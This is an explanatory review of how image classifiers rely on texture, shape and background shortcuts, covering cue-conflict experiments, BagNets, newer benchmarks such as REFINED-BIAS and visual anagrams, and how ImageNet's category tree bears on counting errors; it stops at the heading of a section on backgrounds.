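# Texture and background shortcuts in image classifiers, and how category hierarchies change their errors

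## What are shortcuts, and how are a classifier's errors counted?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of a category, such as "cow" or "container ship". Engineers build one by giving a neural network many labelled photographs and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The classifier is usually accurate on photographs like those in the training set, but can make odd mistakes on others. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that Clarifai, a commercial recognition service, returned for three photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow by the sea, the five labels with the highest confidence were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and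 "seashore". For the third photograph, the labels again included "water" and "beach", and the most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

A cow's body is the same on sand as on grass, so the service may have learned to use grass to recognize cows. Three pictures are weak evidence, but in a controlled experiment with wildlife cameras in the same paper, error rates roughly doubled at sites that were not in the training set.

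### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The network passes these through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. Near the end, it produces a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image. This vector has 1,568 entries in the small network that Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan trained on 30 everyday categories in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (2021).

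A final layer turns the features into one score per class. It multiplies each feature by a weight learned for that class and adds up the products. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. If *z*ₖ is the score of class *k*, its probability is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 3 for cow, 1 for sheep and 0 for horse become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The shares always add up to one over the classes on the list, even when the photograph shows something that is not on the list at all. (Clarifai's labels must come from a different kind of output, since "cow", "pasture" and "grass" cannot each hold 0.99 of a single total.)

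Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In the example it is about 0.17. The loss depends only on that probability, so it would be the same whether the remaining 16 per cent was assigned to sheep or to container ship. A network trained this way on a list of classes, with no relations specified between them, is called a flat classifier.

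One design for the layers that produce the features is the convolutional neural network, or CNN. It slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each one responds at each position. Later layers do the same with the responses of earlier ones, so their filters cover larger and larger regions of the image. Because each filter is applied everywhere, a pattern that moves across the image produces the same response in a new place. CNNs became the dominant design in 2012, when one with 60 million adjustable numbers won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. A later 50-layer CNN, ResNet-50, is still often used as a standard for comparison.

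Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer, which has almost none of this built-in preference for neighbourhoods. It cuts the image into square patches (a 224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels), turns each patch into a vector, and adds a learned code for its position. In every attention layer, each patch can use information from every other patch, at any distance. The network also processes one extra vector, which becomes a summary of the image, and the final layer computes the scores from it. The network has to learn nearly everything about how the patches relate in space from data, so its performance depends on the amount of training data. When trained on about 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, the transformers scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets. With 14 to 300 million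 images, they matched or beat them.

CLIP differs in its training signal. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. For each batch of *N* pairs, training pulls together the vectors of the *N* true pairs and pushes apart those of the *N*² − *N* false combinations. To classify an image, a user lists the class names, the text encoder turns each name into a vector, and CLIP picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's vector, so the classes can change without retraining. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. CLIP's image encoder is either a CNN or a vision transformer, so a comparison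 of "CLIP" with "CNNs" often mixes a difference in data with a difference in design.

### Shortcuts, and why an ordinary test misses them

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The feature the rule relies on, such as grass in pictures of cows, is also called a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change.

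Their toy example shows the mechanism. They trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. On new pictures with the same arrangement the network did very well. When the researchers let stars and moons appear in any corner, it fell to the level of guessing. It had learned the positions and not the shapes. (A CNN would have escaped this particular trap, because its filters treat all positions alike. Which shortcuts are open to a network depends partly on its design.)

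At least three rules solve the original task: one based on shape, one based on location, and one that counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. Machine learning researchers usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then follow the same distribution, and statisticians call the test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. This test catches overfitting, where a network has in effect memorised its training images and fails on new ones. But it cannot distinguish the three rules, because rules that give the same answer on every image a source can produce are equally accurate on images from that source, however large the test set is.

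Real correlations are seldom so perfect, but a shortcut can still be hard to detect. If 95 of every 100 cow photographs in a collection show grass, a rule that answers "cow" whenever there is grass finds 95 of those cows. The five failures appear in the test results, but they look like the ordinary errors of a good classifier, and nothing shows that they have a common cause.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test exposes shortcuts by using images that differ from the training data in a known way. Geirhos and colleagues say such a test should involve a clear shift in the data, have a well-defined right answer, and be hard enough that most current models struggle. Choosing a benchmark for its difficulty is sensible for finding faults, but the results give little idea of how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

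Whether a feature counts as a shortcut also depends on what people want from the classifier, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so a program that only ever sorts photographs from one farm could safely use grass to identify them. But its score on those photographs would not be good evidence that it can recognise cows. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a more serious medical example, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

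Larger models and more varied data have not eliminated the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) catalogues 124 misleading correlations that cause errors in vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Many involve objects that tend to appear together, as when a model takes a person walking with ski poles to be skiing. Others involve a texture, a material or the setting, as when a model takes a person near a lake to be wet. The catalogue shows that these errors exist, but not how common they are.

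### Colour, texture, shape and background

"Surface features" is a loose term, and much of the later argument depends on what it covers. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, give definitions precise enough to use. Colour is chromatic information regardless of layout. Texture is repetitive pattern and fine surface detail, such as the hair of a coat. Shape consists of contours and spatial arrangement. It includes global shape, which is the outline of the whole object, such as a cow's silhouette, and local shape, which is the form of its parts, such as the curve of a horn or the edge of an ear.

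Researchers distinguish global shape from local shape by cutting the image into square tiles and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid destroys the outline but leaves many parts whole. A six-by-six grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, breaks up the parts too. Local shape is harder to separate from texture because the distinction depends on the size of the region considered. For example, a single fish scale has a contour, but a few hundred together form a texture.

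Background is a region of the image (everything outside the object) rather than a visual property, and it has its own colours, textures and shapes. A network that depends on grass may be using its green colour or its fine vertical pattern, and an experiment that only swaps backgrounds will not show which.

Burgert and colleagues also separate two questions that earlier work tended to conflate. The first is which feature determines the prediction when two features point to different classes. The second is reliance, meaning how much accuracy falls when a feature is removed. The answers can differ, which explains part of the disagreement over whether CNNs prefer texture, as Geirhos and colleagues held in 2020.

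### ImageNet and the tree behind it

Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English words that groups synonyms into sets ("synsets") and arranges these sets in a hierarchy from broad to narrow. For example, "chair" is under "furniture" and "bird" is under "vertebrate".

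Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers chose the categories so that none contains another. Some have narrower categories beneath them in the full collection, but the contest ignores these, so the 1,000 classes are the leaves of a trimmed category tree. The subset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered extra images for validation and testing with the same search strategy they had used for the training images, then split these at random between the two sets. Habits of photographers and search engines, such as showing cows on pasture, are therefore likely to appear in all three sets.

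The classes are skewed towards dog breeds. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with breeds to make the task more fine-grained, which brought the total to 120 breeds, or 12 per cent of all classes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that only three classes fall under "person": groom, baseball player and scuba diver. To separate 120 breeds, a network needs features for coats and ears that would be of little use for telling a dog from a ship.

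The tree guided the collection of the images, but classifiers are usually trained without it. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes it as somewhat surprising that the CNN classifiers it studied made no use of the hierarchy in training. Each was trained on a flat list of categories, in which a whippet is as different from a greyhound as from a banana.

People treat the levels of such a tree differently. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that taxonomies of concrete objects have a basic level, at which categories carry the most information and differ most clearly from one another. "Dog" is a basic-level category, with superordinate categories such as "mammal" above it and subordinate ones such as "Chihuahua" below. Ahn and colleagues summarise behavioural findings that adults generally identify objects faster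 and more accurately at the basic level than at the other two, and that children tend to learn basic-level names earlier, although some studies suggest that infants first acquire broader concepts. ImageNet's labels are an odd mix by this standard, since most are subordinate but some are everyday names like "banana".

A trained flat classifier can predict broader categories in the hierarchy by adding the probabilities of the classes within each one. If it spreads its probability for a photograph of a whippet over a dozen breeds, no single breed may lead by much, but their sum, the probability of "dog", is close to one. Burgert and colleagues used this method to compare networks with people on 16 everyday categories.

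### Counting errors

The simplest measure is top-1 error, the share of images for which the classifier's most probable class is not the label. Accuracy is the share for which it is. The ImageNet contest mainly used top-5 error, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the five most probable classes. It did so because each image has only one label, and a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple.

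A confusion matrix keeps more of the information. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell gives the number of images with that combination. Here is an invented example with 100 images per class.

| True class | Predicted Chihuahua | Predicted whippet | Predicted tabby cat | Predicted container ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua | 82 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
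| Whippet | 14 | 84 | 2 | 0 |
| Tabby cat | 3 | 3 | 94 | 0 |
| Container ship | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 360 out of 400, an accuracy of 90 per cent. Of the 40 errors, 29 confuse one breed of dog with the other and 11 confuse a dog with a cat. A second classifier that called those 29 dogs container ships would have the same diagonal and the same accuracy, but most people would call it much worse. Merging the two breeds into "dog" shows the difference, because the first classifier rises to 389 correct answers, or about 97 per cent, while the second stays at 90 per cent.

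The contest organisers knew this, and for a time they also computed an error that grew with the distance between the two classes in the tree. Russakovsky and colleagues report that this measure ranked the entries in the same order as top-1 and top-5 error, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error. That was reasonable for picking a winner, but an identical ranking does not mean that the entries made equally serious mistakes, and a network trained using the tree might have ranked differently on the tree-based measure.

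Even the full confusion matrix does not show why the classifier made its errors. It may have labeled the 15 Chihuahuas as whippets because of their short coats, the shape of their ears or the sofa they were lying on. Finding out which requires changing the pictures and checking whether the labels change.

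## Do image classifiers recognise objects by texture or by shape?

In the most influential experiment on this question, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*) showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always went by the shape, and the networks mostly went by the texture. The result became the standard account of how CNNs differ from human vision, but later experiments support only part of it.

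### A cat with elephant skin

In 2018 the common view was that a CNN detects edges in its early layers, combines them into parts such as wheels and windows, and combines the parts into whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues first tested this view on 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. They also made a greyscale picture, a black silhouette and an edge drawing from each photograph. People and networks recognised almost all the colour and greyscale photographs. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings.

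The networks may have failed on silhouettes because they relied on texture, or only because a solid black shape on white looks so unlike the photographs they were trained on. CNNs tend to fail on any kind of image that differs a lot from their training data. The researchers therefore wanted test images that still looked roughly like photographs, but in which the shape and texture came from different classes.

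They made them with style transfer, a technique that relies on the filter responses of a CNN that someone has already trained. Let *F*ᵢₖ be the response of filter *i* at position *k*. The responses themselves record what is where in the picture, and they serve as its "content". For the "style", the program computes a table, the Gram matrix, with the entries

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ.

Each entry in the Gram matrix measures how strongly filters *i* and *j* respond at the same places, added up over the whole image. The sum doesn't include positions, so two photographs of elephant skin have similar Gram matrices even if their wrinkles are in different places. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its filter responses resemble those of the cat photograph and its Gram matrix resembles that of the elephant skin. The new image has the contours of the cat and a grey, wrinkled surface.

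For the textures, Geirhos and colleagues collected 48 images, three per category. For animals, they used close-ups of fur or skin that filled the frame. For manufactured objects, they used crowds of the same object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only object and texture images that all four of their networks classified correctly, because a hybrid image can't test whether a network relies on shape or texture if the network can't recognise the texture on its own. They made five hybrids for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture category, for a total of 1,280 images. They left out of the scoring the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

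Ten people saw the hybrids, each for a fraction of a second and followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. For the networks, the researchers translated the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". If *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the number that match the texture, then

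shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

The formula excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. In the paper's opening example, ResNet-50 gave the original photograph a 71 per cent probability of being a "tabby cat". It gave the hybrid a 64 per cent probability of being an "Indian elephant", and its top three classes included no cats.

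Two checks supported the result. When the researchers told another group of people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, their answers still leaned substantially towards shape. A network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, also had a texture bias similar to that of one trained on ImageNet.

The researchers then asked whether a CNN could learn to behave differently. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, from a collection of 79,434, and kept the labels. Since the brushwork had nothing to do with the label, texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81 per cent instead of 22. The convolutional design therefore does not force a network to go by texture, and the training data must be at least part of the cause. (The section "Why does training favour surface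 features?" takes up the causes.)

### Classifying from small patches

A network could only get away with ignoring overall shape if ImageNet allowed it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how far a classifier can get without any global shape at all. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which smaller filters replace many of the usual ones, so that each feature vector depends on a square patch of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A linear layer turns the features *f*(*x*ₚ) of each patch into a score for every class, and the network averages the scores over all *P* patches:

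*z*ₖ = (1/*P*) Σₚ *w*ₖ · *f*(*x*ₚ).

A BagNet averages over its patches regardless of their order, so it has no information about where they are. Brendel and Bethge write that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

The BagNets did surprisingly well, matching AlexNet with 17-pixel patches. Geirhos and colleagues later tested the same designs on stylised images, and the comparison shows how much of their success came from local detail. The table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent.

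| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (not limited to patches) | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Because the classifier adds up its patch scores, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches counted most for each class. Human fingers against a greenish background contributed much of the score for tench, a large fish, because people often pose for photos holding one they have caught. The classifier recognised book jackets by the text on the cover, which led to errors on T-shirts and websites with writing on them. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for handheld computers.

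These results do not prove that ordinary networks work the same way, but Brendel and Bethge found some similarities. VGG-16 scored 79.4 per cent on images scrambled to look like textures, compared with 90.1 per cent on the originals, and it combined little information across distances of more than 30 pixels. Deeper and more accurate networks combined more information from distant parts of the image.

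Calling the BagNets' features "texture" is also problematic, because many of the patches that mattered showed fingers, beaks, eyes or legs. These are parts of objects, and the form of a part is local shape by the definitions of Burgert and colleagues in the previous section. BagNets therefore show that a classifier can do without global shape on most of ImageNet, but not that it can do without shape altogether.

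### What is wrong with the hybrid images

Burgert and colleagues similarly object that style transfer carries over more than texture in the cue-conflict images. In one hybrid of a boat and a chair, the supposed chair texture also includes colour and recognisable contours of chairs. A network that answers "chair" may therefore be using the shape of a chair leg.

They also point out that style transfer covers the whole image, including the white area around the object, while the shape occupies only the middle. A CNN pools evidence from all positions, so the texture class has an advantage regardless of the network's own bias. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) by giving 86 networks the hybrids with the texture outside the object removed. The shape was just as visible as before, but shape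 bias (in a version that corrects for accuracy) rose substantially across the networks, by about as much as it does with stylised training. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2018, when the networks showed a weaker texture bias on texture-filled silhouettes with a white background, though they found those images harder to interpret.

Burgert and colleagues' third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons, which are small drawings of shapes and may have nudged unsure participants towards the shape. Results from the group that had to pick the texture cannot rule this out, because that group used the same icons. But icons seem unlikely to explain much of a 96 per cent score, and when Burgert and colleagues ran a study with written category names, people again coped very well without texture.

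Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add evidence that the shape and texture in a hybrid image are not equally recognisable. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in single images, and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict set but only 0.29 for the textures. So people often could not tell what the texture was meant to be, which would raise their shape bias regardless of which cue they preferred. In other hybrids the texture hides the shape, as with a keyboard covered in elephant skin.

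### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature of an ordinary photograph at a time, rather than setting texture against shape, and measured how much accuracy was left. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths an animal's fur but keeps its outline fairly sharp. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale. To disrupt shape, they divided the image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them, using a three-by-three grid for global shape and a six-by-six grid for local shape.

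The test set had 50 photographs for each of 16 categories. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of each photograph. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
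| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away, which suggests that it did not recognise objects mainly by texture. After the six-by-six shuffle it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and that the older ones depend heavily on local shape. The same architecture kept 62 per cent after the shuffle when it was trained with a modern procedure, which used more varied changes to the training images, stronger regularisation and a longer schedule. But modern training did not help every design, since EfficientNet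 still kept only 24 per cent.

On 800 images, however, Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, by their measures, while the six-by-six shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the shape. A network's performance falls further when more is removed, so the 80 and the 28 are not strictly comparable. They report a similar pattern with Gaussian blur, which removes more of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial seams. A 33-pixel window fits inside a 37-pixel tile in only about one position out of fifty, so nearly every patch used by a BagNet of that size would contain a seam. One would therefore expect a steep fall after shuffling even from a network that uses small parts and ignores their arrangement.

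The differences between the rows are more trustworthy, because people and networks were all tested on the same manipulated images. Without texture, people lost 2 per cent of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20 per cent. This is consistent with the old finding that this network uses texture more than people do, although the gap is far smaller than the gap in shape bias.

How much a classifier relies on texture, shape or colour also depends on the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch on five sets of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. On the medical sets, removing colour usually hurt performance most, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. Smoothing the texture hurt performance moderately for tissue and blood cells, but hardly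 at all for retinas and skin. On the satellite images, texture mattered more than it did for medical images or everyday photographs, and removing colour also hurt performance noticeably. Fields and residential areas have no typical outline and are defined largely by a repeating pattern, so it would be odd to call texture a shortcut for these images.

### Problems with the ratio

Kim and colleagues object to the shape-bias formula as well as to the images. Suppose one network gets the shape right on 8 per cent of the hybrids and the texture on 2 per cent, while another gets 80 and 20. Both have a shape bias of 0.8, although the first gets neither right on 90 per cent of the hybrids. A network's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures, even if it is no better at recognising shapes.

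The restricted list of labels causes another distortion. If a network ranks rabbit first and cat second, the scoring records "cat" because rabbit is not among the 16 categories. If the image contains the shape of a cat, the scoring then wrongly counts this answer as recognition by shape.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of restricting the list in a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs. With all 1,000 classes available, the CNNs named the shape in 4 per cent of the hybrids and the texture in 21 per cent, on average. With the restricted list, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. These averages give a shape bias of 0.16 with the full list and 0.40 with the restricted one, so the choice of list alone can change the score substantially. The restricted list does make the comparison with people fairer, because they also had only 16 options and a network with 1,000 would have faced a harder task.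 But with the full list, the average CNN's answer matched neither shape nor texture in three out of four hybrids, and the formula excludes all of those.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images from 20 categories. In ten of them, such as clock and hourglass, shape is the most telling feature, and in the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, it is texture. The images present each feature in as pure a form as the researchers could manage, without blending two objects. For every image they rank all the classes by the network's scores and take the reciprocal of the correct label's rank, so that first place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The average over *N* images is the network's sensitivity to shape,

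*S*ₛₕₐₚₑ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/*r*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is the rank of the correct shape label for image *i*. Ranks of 1, 2 and 100 on three images give a sensitivity of about 0.50, whereas ordinary accuracy would be 0.33. Sensitivity to texture works the same way. The preference for shape is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both, but Kim and colleagues also report the two sensitivities separately, so a network that is bad at everything no longer looks the same as one that is good at everything.

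On this benchmark ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, practically even. On the cue-conflict images it has 0.77.

The drop is large enough to matter, but the new number also has limits. It compares how well a network recognises clocks by their shape with how well it recognises strawberries by their surface, and a different choice of categories could shift the balance. Kim and colleagues support their benchmark partly by showing that its results match expectations. For instance, training methods meant to increase reliance on shape raise the shape preference it measures, while the cue-conflict images show this effect less consistently. But the results could also match expectations that are wrong. And because the benchmark's images contain no conflict between shape and texture, ResNet-50's score of 0.49 does not show which cue the network would follow if the two disagreed.

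### One set of tiles, two animals

Both of these newer tests provide little information about global shape in the strict sense, which is how an object's parts fit together. Doshi and colleagues isolated global shape with visual anagrams, sets of 16 square tiles that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

They made the anagrams with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the current picture as if it were an image of a wolf. It then rearranges the picture's tiles and estimates the noise again, as if the result were an image of an elephant. It moves the tiles of the second estimate back to their original places, adds the two estimates and uses the sum to remove noise from the picture. After many steps, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an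 elephant in the other.

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly. There are nine categories, so guessing gets about one pair in 81 right. A network that only uses the contents of the tiles would give both pictures the same answer and score zero. Weakening that network's response to texture would not raise its score, which is the main advantage of this measure over shape bias.

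ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs (17 per cent). The three BagNets each solved between one and four, so any clues where two tiles meet are not enough. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels solved 17 pairs. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with text, solved 56, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower (75 against 76 per cent). The best networks came close to human performance.

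Stylised training greatly increased shape bias but made little or no difference to this score. Doshi and colleagues also found that the parts of the image that influenced a stylised ResNet-50 were often small, richly textured fragments. The network seems to have learned to ignore the texture that the paintings had made useless, without learning to recognise whole objects. This weakens the original description of its features as "shape-based", at least if shape means global shape.

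To see where the ability comes from, the researchers tested DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, by restricting which patches could share information in one layer at a time. When patches in a middle layer could use information only from patches one or two steps away, the anagram score collapsed. When they could use only more distant patches, the score hardly changed. Restricting the ordinary label-trained transformer to near patches had less effect. A transformer's design allows it to combine distant parts of an image, but whether it learns to do so evidently depends on its training.

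The pictures are computer-generated paintings of animals in black on grey. Each of the 72 pairs counts for 1.4 percentage points, so small differences in score mean little, but the gap between 17 and 56 pairs is large.

### Does a shape-biased network work better?

The 2018 paper claimed in its subtitle that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. Its evidence came from ResNet-50s trained in different ways. One was trained on ordinary and stylised images together, then on ordinary images alone. It reached a top-1 accuracy of 76.7 per cent on ImageNet, against 76.1 for the standard version, and also gave better results when used to locate objects in pictures. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, training on both sets together lowered the error from 76.7 to 69.3.

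But an appendix to the paper reports that the network trained only on stylised images, which had the 81 per cent shape bias, had a corruption error of 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's. It did better with noise but much worse with some kinds of blur. If shape bias caused robustness, this network should have been more robust than the standard one. The benefit may instead have come from more varied training images.

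Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested the claim on 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, so differences in design or amount of data could not affect the comparison. Networks with more shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary test images. The network that did best on especially difficult natural photographs had a shape bias of just 0.17. They found no reliable benefit from shape bias on corrupted images.

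They did find that, among networks trained without adversarial training, those with more shape bias performed moderately better on sketches, cartoons and similar images. Adversarial training uses images with tiny changes chosen to fool the network. One of the three test sets behind the finding is Stylized-ImageNet, where a network that ignores texture has an obvious advantage. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias near 0.5 resisted such attacks best, and those further towards either shape or texture did worse. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that shape bias cannot predict in general how well a network copes with new conditions.

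These studies measured shape bias with cue-conflict images, so the measurement could be at fault. Kim and colleagues tested whether it affects the link between shape bias and accuracy. With the cue-conflict images, they found the same contradiction as in the literature. Texture-biased networks were more accurate when only the training varied, but shape-biased networks were more accurate when only the architecture varied. With REFINED-BIAS, a higher shape preference went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among 32 ResNet-50s, the more accurate networks were also more sensitive to both shape and texture.

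That agreement between sensitivity and accuracy is a little less impressive than it sounds, because a network that is good at ImageNet will probably also recognise ImageNet categories from partial information. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that a network has to give up texture to gain shape. These comparisons only cover accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so they don't show whether the new shape preference would predict robustness better than the old one.

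Doshi and colleagues report a strong link between their anagram score and robustness. Across 86 networks, the score had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy under noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Correlations with the tendency to classify by the object rather than the background were 0.76 for the anagram score and 0.32 for shape bias. But the 86 networks differ in design, size and training data, and a large transformer trained on a huge collection may solve anagrams and resist noise for separate reasons. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided this problem, and many of the correlations from earlier studies disappeared. The anagram score looks like a better predictor than shape bias, but showing that seeing whole shapes makes a network robust would require an experiment that raises the score while holding design and data constant.

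### Networks that learn from images and text

In all three of the newer tests, image encoders trained with text are among the closest to people. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP kept 75.8 per cent of its accuracy without local shape, almost the same as people. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, a related encoder, were near the top in the anagram test. Kim and colleagues tested three encoders from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. All three showed a statistically significant preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, but only one did on the cue-conflict images.

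The newest result is similar. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on hybrids made from a small version of ImageNet, standard image encoders mostly followed the texture, while encoders that received guidance from language during training shifted clearly towards shape. This is another conflict test, however, so a weaker response to texture could produce the same shift even if the guided encoders recognise shape no better.

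DINOv2 learned without captions or labels, but it too solved many of the anagrams (44 of 72 in one version) and preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS. Captions therefore do not seem necessary for a shape preference, though they might encourage one, since using the word "dog" for every kind of coat might push an encoder towards what dogs have in common. DINOv2 and the CLIP family were both trained on very large and varied collections, with a goal other than sorting ImageNet into 1,000 classes. Either could be responsible. Size alone is probably not enough, since Gavrikov and Keuper mention a ResNet-50 that learned from an additional 100 million images without labels and still had a shape bias of 0.21, the same as the standard ResNet-50.

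### Why preference and reliance can differ

When a hybrid image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, and a standard ResNet-50 assigns it to one of those two classes, it picks the texture class nearly four times out of five. Yet the network keeps four fifths of its accuracy when a filter removes about half of the texture. Flaws in the hybrid images explain part of the discrepancy, but one network could produce both results even with perfect images, as a small invented example shows.

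Suppose a network scores each class by adding up the evidence from shape and texture. In a photograph of a cat, the shape adds 2 points to the score for "cat" and the fur adds 3, while no other class scores more than 1. The network would still answer "cat" from the shape or the fur alone, so it does not rely on either feature in the sense of needing it to be right. If the cat is given elephant skin, worth 3 points for "elephant", the network answers "elephant" by 3 points to 2. If the same happens with every such hybrid, the network has a shape bias of zero, even though it would recognise every cat in the collection by shape alone.

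The conflict test shows only whether shape or texture has more influence when the two disagree. Testing whether a classifier can manage without a feature requires removing that feature. Geirhos and colleagues ran the conflict test, and their result has held up under their conditions. Gavrikov and Keuper obtained a shape bias of 0.21 for the standard ResNet-50, against the original 0.22. But it was a mistake to conclude from this result that "CNNs recognise objects by texture", because shape and texture indicate the same category in most photographs.

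Depending on what is unusual about a picture, a classifier may have to cope with missing detail or with misleading texture. A blurred lens removes fine detail, so the result depends on how well the classifier can use what is left. A cat-shaped cushion covered in zebra print has a misleading surface, and a classifier that handles blur well may still label it a zebra.

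## How much does the background decide the answer?

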